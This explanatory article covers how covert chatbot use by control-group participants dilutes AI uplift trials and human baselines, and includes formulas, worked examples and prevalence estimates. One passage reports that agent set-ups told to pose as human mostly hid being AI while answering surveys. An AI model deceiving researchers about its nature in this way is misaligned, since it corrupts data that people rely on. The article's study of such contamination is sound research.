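# Covert AI use in control groups and human baselines

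## What a group without AI is for, and how AI gets into it

In studies of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people, researchers assign the control group to work without the AI under study and give the treatment group access to it. Covert AI use is AI use that breaks the study's rules and that the participant does not disclose at the time. It does the most damage in the control group, because researchers cannot observe how the treatment group would have done without the AI and use the control group's results as an estimate.

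Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot helps junior doctors write discharge letters. It gives the chatbot to 100 doctors, and over a month the average grade for their letters rises from 60 to 70 out of 100. A month of practice would have improved their letters anyway, so the chatbot may account for little of the gain. Comparing doctors who like chatbots with doctors who avoid them does not work either, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. A randomized trial solves both problems. The hospital takes 200 doctors and decides at random who gets the chatbot. The two groups then start out alike on average, in skill and in everything else, and both get the month of practice. If the doctors with the chatbot average 70 and those without it average 64, the estimated effect of access is 70 − 64 = 6 points.

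That subtraction is valid only if the control doctors scored 64 without AI. If a fifth of them quietly drafted their letters with ChatGPT, the 64 already includes some of the chatbot's effect, and the difference will usually be too small.

Researchers call a trial of this kind an uplift study, or human uplift study. Uplift is the gain in human performance on a task from having access to AI, compared with people without it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of such work. They apply the term to randomized trials and similar designs that measure how AI changes human performance on a task, but admit that it is a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for the same reason and prefers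 "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero.

### Three measurements that need people without AI

Measuring uplift is the most direct use of a group without AI. Some uplift studies measure benefits, such as faster programming or better legal work. Others test whether AI would help an untrained person do something harmful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the second kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had internet access, and the other also had large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Underestimating uplift is the worrying error in a trial like this, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

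Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability, or the failure to gain it, as a result of working with AI. To measure it, researchers have one group work with AI for a while and a control group work without it, then test both groups without AI. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that a one-hour experiment cannot show whether workers acquire lasting skills or become dependent on the tool. But Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite work in which even a brief encounter with an LLM hindered people's later performance without one. Covert use can spoil such a study at two points. Controls may use AI during the practice period, and so miss the unaided practice that was supposed to distinguish them from the treated group. Participants in either group, including treated participants who have come to rely on AI, may also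 use it during the final test, which then no longer measures unaided ability.

A human baseline is a measured level of human performance with which an AI system's score is compared, so the AI takes the place of the treatment group. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares AI systems with human experts on research "taste", roughly the judgement that goes into choosing experiments and making sense of their results. It recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline. All of them worked with the same AI coding model but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A participant who already has an AI tool open can break that rule with one question, and because the best attempt sets the baseline, a single rule-breaker may be enough to raise it for a whole task. Paskov and colleagues reserve the term "control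 condition" for the comparison group inside a trial, but both baselines and control conditions require people to work without AI and researchers to be right that they did.

### Contamination, spillover and uptake

Contamination occurs when participants assigned to work without AI use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a workplace example in which control participants hear about the tool from treated colleagues and start using it informally. Contamination overlaps with covert use, but it can also happen without concealment. A control participant may openly report a lapse, or may read an AI-written summary without realizing that AI wrote it.

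Spillover is indirect exposure of the control group to AI. A treated employee passes AI-generated templates to untreated colleagues on the same team, and their work improves although none of them has opened a chatbot. Spillover needs contact between the groups, so it is mostly a problem of classrooms, laboratories and offices. Contamination needs no contact at all, and can occur among strangers who each take part from home. (Rilla and colleagues use "LLM Spillover" for something else: changes in how people behave because they expect LLMs to be present or have grown used to them, even when no LLM is involved in the study.)

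Uptake is the share of a group that uses AI, whatever the researchers assigned. It is rarely complete, even in the treatment group. For example, an Argentine trial, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), gave treated participants a ChatGPT-based assistant on the same page as the task and told them that using it was optional. Contamination is uptake above zero in the control group. A trial therefore compares two levels of uptake, and the gap between them can be much narrower than the labels "AI" and "no AI" imply.

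### Why AI is harder to withhold than a drug

Randomized trials became standard in medicine, where the people who run a trial usually control the supply of an experimental drug, so patients outside the treatment group can't buy it. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed drew this contrast and expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials, especially when the controls have internet access. A control participant can open a capable chatbot on a phone in seconds, for free, and a competitor's product will often do nearly as well as the model under study.

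Long trials make covert AI use a bigger problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools "after hours" and bring the results back to the task. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the laptops they supplied and on the laboratory's network, but participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions and went home in between.

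Medicine also has placebos, which keep patients from knowing which group they are in, but no one has a convincing placebo for a chatbot. People in the control group generally know they don't have AI, and this can change how hard they work. Some get discouraged. Others, according to *Principles and Guidelines*, work harder to prove that they can match the people with AI, and the chatbot on their phone is an obvious shortcut.

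### How AI gets in

Participants use AI least deliberately when it is built into other software. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI writes a growing share of what they find, so a control group with "internet only" may often read AI output. Text editors and grammar checkers can also use AI to complete or rewrite sentences. A participant who accepts such a suggestion has hardly decided to use AI, and might in good faith deny having used it.

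Habit is another reason participants use AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT for every email may open it during a study before thinking about the rules. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people for small online tasks. They matched the ChatGPT histories that the workers donated to records of the studies the workers had completed. An increase of one standard deviation in a worker's daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds of AI help on a given submission. This included permitted help, because the researchers seldom knew a study's rules. Some researchers have the habit too. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about crowdworkers' use of LLMs. Nine said they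 had used generative AI to fill in parts of that survey, which the instructions did not forbid.

Help with wording is more deliberate, though many participants would not consider it cheating. They have an answer and want it translated, corrected or made more fluent. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, mention an earlier set of interviews with 17 online participants who used LLMs to polish their responses rather than to create them. Xu and Malkin think such editing would not affect a study's results. That seems right for a survey of opinions on privacy, which is their field, but it is wrong for the hospital's trial, where graders score the writing.

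Some participants go further and have the chatbot answer for them, often only on particular questions. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference. Live interviews can be affected too. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* describes paid on-screen interviews about using chatbots for mental health. One participant eventually admitted that he barely used them that way. He said that people like him have ChatGPT predict the interviewer's questions and rehearse the answers, and that some keep the script beside the screen and read it out word for word.

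In the most extreme case, the person is replaced by an automated agent, which combines a language model with software that reads web pages, clicks and types. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agent set-ups each complete the same online survey 40 times without human help. The most expensive cost $1.81 per survey, more than the £0.75 that human participants had earned. The three built entirely from freely downloadable parts cost only electricity to run for anyone who already had the hardware. Only one of the nine regularly disclosed that it was an AI, but the experimenters had instructed all of them to pose as human. In Xu and Malkin's experiments, agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Agents still make up a very small share of respondents on most platforms, and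 they cannot take part in supervised laboratory studies.

The boundaries between these routes are soft. A participant may begin by asking for a better word and end by accepting a whole paragraph.

### Why participants do it

Money is the plainest motive, because online tasks usually pay a fixed fee and whoever finishes sooner earns more per hour. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) noted early on, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, that this gives crowdworkers a reason to use LLMs. Xu and Malkin add that people who answer a political or product survey may see their opinion change something, whereas most participants in a scientific survey get only the payment. However, Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in studies that paid more and in studies that took longer. This is only an association, because they did not vary the pay themselves, but raising the fee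 may not make participants comply. Participants who used AI also ran almost no risk of losing the fee. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which there was a payment decision and instructions that visibly prohibited AI.

Bonuses for good performance reward quality as well as speed. In the Argentine trial, participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos in gift cards, depending on how well they did. Experimenters offer such bonuses so that people will make a proper effort, but the bonuses also give control participants a reason to use ChatGPT. The more AI helps with the task, the stronger that reason is.

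Other motives have little to do with money. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports on a survey of about 800 Prolific users. The most common reason they gave for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they turned to it when the instructions were unclear. Zulkey suggests that boredom or burnout could also tempt people. Participants with a weak command of the study's language have a further reason to use an LLM, which can translate the instructions and tidy up their replies. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) lists manipulating a study's outcome as a possible motive, alongside saving effort and maximising pay, though only a few participants may want to do this. Most of the Prolific users said they had never used AI for open-ended answers. They tended to give moral reasons, and many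 thought it would be cheating. Participants therefore do not all need the same deterrent, and some need none.

### Why it leaves little trace

Researchers have no test for AI use in a finished answer comparable to the blood tests that can often show whether a patient took a drug. Someone who used AI to polish their own idea and someone who had no idea of their own may submit nearly identical paragraphs, which Xu and Malkin regard as the central difficulty for researchers. Attention checks, the simple questions that catch careless respondents, do not help much, because LLMs pass them easily. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from the technical literature that reliably telling human free text from AI-assisted free text is "not yet feasible". Many answers also contain no free text to examine. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified involved ratings,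 multiple-choice items or exact answers, which look the same whether a person or an AI chose them.

Monitoring a participant's screen catches some AI use, but not use on a second device. An earlier version of the paper on LLM pollution, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), describes a study that used bot detection, a question with hidden text that only software would read, and a block on copying and pasting. Several participants passed every check and still gave identical, nonsensical answers. AI use might explain this, but so might one person with several accounts, which the safeguards would also have missed. Participants who are asked directly may not admit to breaking the rules because they may expect to lose their payment. The interviewee in the Data & Society study confessed only after about 25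 minutes, when the researchers had assured him that he would be paid either way.

### The other "contamination"

In machine learning, "contamination" usually refers to benchmark contamination, or training-data leakage, in which a model is trained on text that includes the questions or answers from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI systems). The model may then reproduce answers from its training data, so that its score overstates its ability. Covert AI use instead contaminates the human side of a comparison.

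Leaked questions and covert AI use can both distort a comparison between a model and a human baseline. Leaked questions raise the model's score, while covert AI use generally raises the human one. These errors push the comparison in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal, so researchers should not count on them to cancel out. They also require different precautions. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not stop a participant from consulting a chatbot. A participant who does so may even leak confidential questions by pasting them into a service whose provider trains future models on users' conversations.

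## Working out how covert use changes the result

How much covert AI use distorts a trial depends mostly on the share of each group that uses AI, written here as t for the treatment group and c for the control group. In the hospital's trial, if every doctor with the chatbot used it and a fifth of the controls secretly used ChatGPT, then t = 1 and c = 0.2.

### The dilution formula

Suppose that participants would average μ points without AI, and that AI adds δ points to the score of anyone who uses it. Randomization makes μ the same in both groups, apart from chance. The treatment group then averages μ + tδ and the control group averages μ + cδ. When the researchers subtract one from the other, μ cancels:

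measured difference = (t − c) × δ

The hospital measured an effect of 6 points. Since t − c = 0.8, the true effect is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 points, and the controls, who averaged 64, would have averaged 62.5 without ChatGPT.

The measured difference here is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, regardless of who used AI. Statisticians call the shrinking of this effect "dilution". *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that the two groups' experience of treatment becomes more alike than the investigators intended. Treated participants who ignore the AI dilute the result in the same way, so a trial with t = 0.8 and no contamination also measures four fifths of the effect.

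Few AI trials allow an estimate of both quantities. One that does is by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled a sample of the recordings. AI went unused in 16.4% of the recordings where it was allowed, and turned up in 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden, at least once apparently by accident. So t is about 0.84, c is about 0.06, and the trial measured about 78% of the effect of using AI. Most of the loss came from permitted AI that nobody used. (The 16.4% leaves out AI autocomplete, which the programmers had on for most of the permitted tasks, so one could also argue for a higher t.)

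The formula holds even if covert users are not typical, as long as AI adds as many points to their scores as to everyone else's. Weak doctors may be the most likely to cheat, for example, but randomization puts about as many of them in each group, so their low scores cancel out. Simulations of medical trials in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) support this. When patients crossed over to the other group's treatment, the intention-to-treat estimate moved toward zero, whether the patients who switched had better or worse prospects than the rest. If an analysis drops the rule-breakers, randomization no longer ensures that the groups are balanced.

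### The cost in sample size

A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. The random error in a group's average falls with the square root of the group's size, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Contamination and low uptake shrink the difference by a factor of t − c, and the sample must therefore grow by a factor of

1 / (t − c)²

to keep the same statistical power, meaning the same chance of detecting a real effect. With t = 1 and c = 0.3, this is 1 / 0.49, or about 2.04. Development economists have long planned around this penalty, because many people whom they offer a loan or a course never take it up. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the extreme case of a 10-point gap in uptake, which calls for 100 times the sample.

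The table shows the penalty when everyone in the treatment group uses AI. The last column is for a trial designed to have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level if nobody cheats.

| Controls who use AI | Share of the effect measured | Sample needed, compared with a clean trial | Power if the sample stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.1 times | 76% |
| 12.5% | 87.5% | 1.3 times | 69% |
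| 20% | 80% | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 times | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 times | 29% |

The 12.5% row is realistic for trials outside AI research. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in mental-health trials, typically about one in eight control participants received the treatment. At 30%, a trial planned to have an 80% chance of success has only about a 50% chance. If 30% of controls use the AI (c = 0.3) and only 80% of treated participants do (t = 0.8), the sample must be four times as large as it would be with full compliance.

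The increase in sample size needed to offset covert use multiplies with other increases. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, where most fields use 0.05. The stricter threshold raises the required sample by about 70%. With 30% contamination as well, a study needs about three and a half times as many participants as it would at 0.05 with no contamination.

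Recruiting more people restores statistical power but does not reduce the bias. A contaminated trial with 10,000 participants will estimate (t − c)δ very precisely, and its narrow confidence interval may exclude the true effect. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about medical trials in which one group has more contamination than the other. Researchers can instead divide the measured difference by an estimate of t − c, but that correction requires further assumptions.

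### An example with a rare outcome

Many trials count successes instead of averaging scores. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a laboratory task without AI and 20% can with it, and that 30% of the controls use AI covertly. The control group's success rate becomes

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

The difference between the groups falls from 15 points to 10.5, as the formula predicts (0.7 × 15). But people usually report rare outcomes as ratios, and the ratio falls from 4 to 20 / 9.5, or about 2.1. The study would therefore report that AI doubles success rather than quadruples it, although fewer than a third of the controls cheated. The ratio falls by a larger proportion than the difference because the control rate is its denominator, and the extra successes nearly double that rate, from 5% to 9.5%.

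If everyone in the treatment group uses AI and R is the true ratio, the measured ratio is

R / (1 + c(R − 1))

However large R is, this can never exceed 1/c. With 30% contamination, no trial can show more than about a 3.3-fold increase, even if the task is impossible without the model. Conversely, if a trial finds a four-fold increase, then, sampling error aside, at most a quarter of its controls can have had the full benefit of AI.

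Covert use also increases the required sample size somewhat more than the simple rule implies, because a success rate of 9.5% is noisier than one of 5%. By the standard approximation, a clean trial of this task needs about 73 people per group for 80% power, while one with covert use needs about 176, or 2.4 times as many.

The treatment group's success rate remains 20% because covert AI use by the controls doesn't affect how the treated participants perform. The treatment group alone therefore shows what novices can achieve with the model, though not how much the model contributed. In the virus-workflow trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Cheating among the controls cannot have affected that figure, though with so few successes the true rate could be as high as about 13%. The comparison between the groups is much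 more fragile. Five of the 76 controls succeeded (6.6%), but if two of them had succeeded only because they used a chatbot, the controls' success rate without AI would have been lower than the LLM group's. Four controls reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### When the error does not run toward zero

The formula assumes that AI does the same for everyone who uses it, in either group. Without that assumption, let g be the average gain that covert users get from whatever AI they use. Their cheating raises the control group's average by c × g, so the measured difference falls by c × g. Three things can follow:

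- If AI helps both the treated participants and the covert users, the estimate moves toward zero.
- If c × g is larger than the whole gain in the treatment group, the estimate passes zero and comes out with the wrong sign.
- If AI hurts the covert users while it helps people on average, or helps them while it hurts people on average, the estimate moves away from zero and exaggerates the effect.

The measured difference depends on how much the covert users gain from AI. In a trial where AI adds 10 points on average, everyone in the treatment group uses it and 30% of the controls use it covertly, the simple formula gives a measured difference of 7 points. If the covert users are the people AI helps most, and they gain 20 points each, the difference is 10 − 6 = 4 points. If they gain only 2 points each, it is 9.4. As long as covert users have the same AI as the treatment group, people who would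 cheat use it whichever group they are in, so their gains cancel out. The measured difference is then (1 − c) times the average gain of those who obey, and it is negative only if AI lowers their scores on average.

Some evidence suggests that people can tell where AI will help them. METR (2026), the research organization behind the trial by Becker and colleagues, repeated it from August 2025 with 57 developers. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% overall. A developer who breaks the no-AI rule only on such tasks removes more of the effect than the number of violations implies. This sorting makes contamination worse in the control group, but in the treatment group it means that low uptake reduces statistical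 power less, because the people who take up the treatment are those who gain most from it. In the World Bank post's example, halving uptake cut power from 99.7% to 64.7% if uptake was unrelated to the gains, but only to 90.4% if people sorted themselves perfectly.

However, people do not always sort this way. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, studied Head Start, a US early-childhood education programme, and found larger effects for children who were less likely to take part. Similarly, the participants who would gain most from a chatbot may be those who have never thought of using one. Without data on who cheats, researchers should not assume that g is above or below the average.

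Controls who use AI choose their own model, which may be better or worse than the one under study. If the model under study adds 10 points and 30% of the controls use a free chatbot that adds 4, the measured difference is 8.8 points. If those controls instead pay for a newer model that adds 15, the difference is 5.5. The sign can change if uptake in the treatment group is also poor. If half the treatment group uses the model under study (t = 0.5) and 40% of the controls use the newer one (c = 0.4), the treatment group gains 5 points on average and the controls gain 6, so access to a helpful model appears to make people perform slightly worse. This reversal is most likely when the treatment group has to use an older or heavily restricted model.

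Labour economists met this problem in trials of training programmes, where people who were turned away found similar courses elsewhere. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues warned in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* (2000) that a programme can be ineffective relative to close substitutes even though the type of service they all provide works. Head Start draws about a third of its participants from competing preschools with public funding, and Kline and Walters show that this reduces its measured effect on test scores. A comparison with substitutes can help someone decide whether one more chatbot will make a difference. But covert use leaves the control group an accidental mix of people with and without substitutes, so the trial measures neither the effect of one more chatbot nor the effect of AI compared with no AI.

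**Scores near the ceiling.** On a test with a maximum score, AI can add fewer points for participants who would already score high, so the effect of contamination depends on who the covert users are. Suppose half the participants would score 60 without AI, the other half would score 90, and AI brings all of them to 95. The average gain is 20 points, and with 30% contamination the simple formula gives a measured difference of 14. If all the covert users come from the weaker half, they gain 35 points each and the measured difference is 9.5, less than half the true gain. If they all come from the stronger half, they gain 5 points each and the measured difference is 18.5.

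The formula also treats AI use as all or nothing. The four controls in the trial by Hong and colleagues reported using AI in at most a quarter of their sessions. Counting each of them as a quarter of a user would be reasonable if the benefit grew in proportion to use. But on a task with one difficult step, a single question to a chatbot could provide most of the benefit.

Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. When AI slows people down, dilution makes the measured slowdown smaller than the true one. If AI had the same effect on every task, using it on all the permitted tasks and none of the forbidden ones would have produced a slowdown of about 24%.

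Cheating could have exaggerated the slowdown only if developers cheated on tasks where AI saved them time. To produce the whole 19%, each violation would have had to save more than five hours, nearly three times the length of an average task, and the researchers had asked for tasks of two hours at most. Only 54 recordings were checked, and three showed violations, so the true rate might be as high as about 15%. Even then, each violation would have had to save about two hours, the length of an average task. Covert use therefore can't explain the result, although the result is now out of date. In the later trial, METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates are probably too low because developers increasingly refuse to do some of their work without AI.

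For human baselines and studies of deskilling, the direction of the error has to be worked out afresh.

### Why the same error costs more in a safety trial

Suppose a software company reports that its assistant saves programmers 10% of their time, but some of the controls were covertly using a rival assistant. The true saving is usually larger. A customer who relies on the 10% figure will then save more time than expected, and the company has reason to look for covert users because they make its product look worse.

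Now suppose the company tests whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, and finds little difference between the groups. If some of the controls used AI, the true uplift is again larger than the measured uplift, but this time the error may lead the company to release a dangerous model. The company also has less reason to look for covert users, since they make its product look safer.

Medicine has the same asymmetry. Most drug trials are meant to show that a treatment works, and patients who cross over make that harder. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin, so anything that makes the groups more alike makes that easier to show. According to Mo and colleagues, if only 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and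 10%. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes an extreme case in which all the patients stop taking either drug soon after they enrol. The investigators could not show that one drug was better, but they would probably declare each non-inferior to the other. Likewise, if every control in a pathogen trial used a capable chatbot on a phone, the researchers would find almost no uplift from the model under study, however dangerous it was.

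Safety trials often rest on an upper bound, the largest effect still compatible with the data, and contamination lowers this bound too. US regulators used to require makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the upper confidence limit for the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was below 1.3. *Causal inference methods to assess safety upper bounds in randomized trials* (Wang, Berlin and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial with an upper limit of 1.2 in which 40% of patients were not taking their assigned treatment. The drug would have passed, but the relative risk for patients who take it as prescribed could well be above 1.3.

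Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task in their workflow by about 1.4, and that an effect above 2.62 is unlikely. Undisclosed LLM use by the controls would raise that upper bound. Solving the ratio formula for R shows that if 5% of the controls had the full benefit of an LLM, a measured ratio of 2.62 would mean a true ratio of about 2.9. If 20% did, the true ratio would be about 4.4. These figures are rough because the bound comes from a statistical model that pools several tasks, and nothing in the exit survey suggests that contamination was near 20%. But they show that a modest amount of undisclosed use could raise a reassuring bound to a worrying level.

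Covert use is much less of a problem for a safety trial that finds a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and found that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers could see every use of LLMs on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought it unlikely on the written tasks, because most of those participants were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. If some of the controls did use LLMs, the true uplift was probably even greater than the study measured, so its warning would still hold.

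Covert AI use can hide a benefit in a productivity trial, just as it can hide a danger in a safety trial. A manager who cancels a useful tool because of such a trial makes the same mistake as someone who judges a dangerous model safe, though the consequences are less serious. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to make clear which effects an uplift study has enough power to detect. For a finding of little or no effect, the power calculation should use a realistic value of t − c. A trial planned for 80% power with no cheating has only a 61% chance of detecting the same effect if a fifth of its controls use AI.

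## Estimating how much covert use to expect

To plan a trial, researchers need to estimate c, the share of controls who will use AI anyway. For online experiments, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful estimate. It analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in three studies on Prolific between May and July 2025. A script in the survey flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed suspiciously few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then compared each flagged answer with its keystrokes to see whether the participant could have typed it. About 9% of participants submitted answers that seemed to come from somewhere else, despite measures to deter this.

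Sampling error alone gives a range of about 7% to 11% for the true rate. Keystrokes look the same whether the pasted text came from a chatbot or a friend, so the 9% covers outsourcing of any kind. The method also misses participants who read an answer off a phone and type it in, because they press the normal number of keys. Xu and Malkin doubt that people do this, since retyping saves no time. That is plausible for a survey of opinions, but in a test with right answers, people may retype a chatbot's answer because it is better than their own. For a trial that scores performance, 9% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

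Participants with outsourced answers outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above about 93% of the rest. If AI accounted for the whole of that gap, 9% contamination would raise a control group's average by 0.09 × 1.5, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The simulations by Asher and colleagues gave a milder result. As Sehgal and colleagues summarize it, 10% contamination shrank an effect of 0.40 standard deviations to 0.36. A study would then need up to 30% more participants. (The dilution formula gives the same 10% loss and a 23% larger sample.)

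The same participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a geolocation with someone else in the study. Asher and colleagues take this as a hint of proxy use, which hides people's location by routing their connection through another computer. One person with several accounts would produce a similar pattern. Some of the 9% may therefore be organized fraud, which a hospital that recruits its own doctors would not face.

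Xu and Malkin found a similar rate in July and August 2025. They gave 50 people on Prolific a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and four of them (8%) copied and pasted in ways that suggested they had used a chatbot. The same was true of one person out of 50 in a ten-minute version, and of none of the 50 people who had been asked not to use AI. With groups this small, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19% where they measured 8%, and as high as 7% where they measured zero.

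Copying or pasting of any kind is much weaker evidence of AI use. Rilla and colleagues saw 45% of participants copy or paste on one page of a Prolific pilot study. In the main study, which blocked both, 4.7% tried. People also copy text for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word, so neither figure is a count of AI users.

### What ChatGPT histories show

All these estimates infer AI use from traces in the survey. Sehgal and colleagues have more direct evidence from donated ChatGPT histories, which they matched to Prolific records. The data cover 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. An LLM read any ChatGPT conversation the worker had during a task and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied part of the answer. It agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100 submissions. By this measure, ChatGPT helped with 1.00% of submissions,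 with no detectable rise over the period.

Yet 68% of the same workers had used it for a study at least once. The two figures are compatible because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who uses ChatGPT for one task in a thousand has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 1,750 tasks. Only 13.5% of the workers had help on 2% or more of their submissions. Twenty-one of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.40%.

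One percent is still too low an estimate for most control groups. It is an average over everything these workers did on Prolific, including tasks they abandoned, and many tasks give people little reason to open a chatbot. It also excludes cases where ChatGPT only edited or translated the worker's own answer, and all use of other AI services, although 76.5% of the workers used at least one of those services more than once a month.

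Other biases would make the figure too high. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of a broader Prolific sample, and some of the studies may have allowed AI. Sehgal and colleagues can't tell whether their figure is too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. It is probably most accurate for short surveys with no right answers and no bonus.

### What workers and researchers report

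In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers who had not been selected for AI use. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The rest took part in a list experiment, a technique for asking embarrassing questions. Each participant sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it estimates the share of people it applies to. That estimate was 14.2%, not significantly higher than the figure from direct questioning.

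Both figures look like underestimates. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of those have used it in a study, then at least 43% of all workers have used it in a study, three or four times as many as reported doing so. That calculation errs on the high side, because the people who donated their histories were experienced workers with many opportunities to use it. Forgetting may explain the gap as much as lying does. A worker may not remember asking ChatGPT one question a thousand tasks ago, which would also explain why the anonymity of the list made so little difference.

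Denial is a more likely explanation when researchers ask about the survey a participant has just finished. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants said they had not used an LLM, including the five whose pasting suggested they had.

Estimates also depend on what counts as use. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 German residents on Prolific in June 2026. They found that 6% reported using AI to generate answers or choose options, 73% reported no AI use, and the rest reported using it for minor changes to their language. The relevant figure is 6% for a study of opinions, but 27% for a study of writing quality, where changes to language also count.

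In the survey of about 800 Prolific users that Zulkey described in 2024, about a third admitted using LLMs on open-ended questions, though fewer than 10% did so very frequently. The lower figure of 11–14% in 2026 probably does not reflect a fall in use, since the ChatGPT histories show no such trend. The earlier researchers had promised that an admission would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies, which may have made people more honest.

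*Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024) surveyed workers on three platforms about their AI use at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the two rounds, but workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) reported using AI much more often than those on Prolific and Clickworker.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Most respondents worked in language technology. To spot AI use, they relied mainly on an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion, and only five used automated detectors.

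The 44% is a share of researchers, so it can't be used to estimate c. If AI contributed to 1% of answers, a study with 200 participants would have an 87% chance of including at least one such answer. So most of the 56 researchers who noticed nothing probably collected some AI-written text too, unless their precautions were unusually good.

### Mechanical Turk since 2023

A much higher estimate, 33–46%, dates from around 1 June 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical journal abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It labelled 21 of them (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98% probability. Because there were so few summaries, the two estimates' confidence intervals together span 20% to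 61%.

The researchers chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM, and the instructions did not mention AI. The estimate therefore applies to people who had a strong incentive to use ChatGPT and had not been asked to avoid it. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated LLM use at roughly 35% among Prolific workers who were given the same kind of task a few weeks later.

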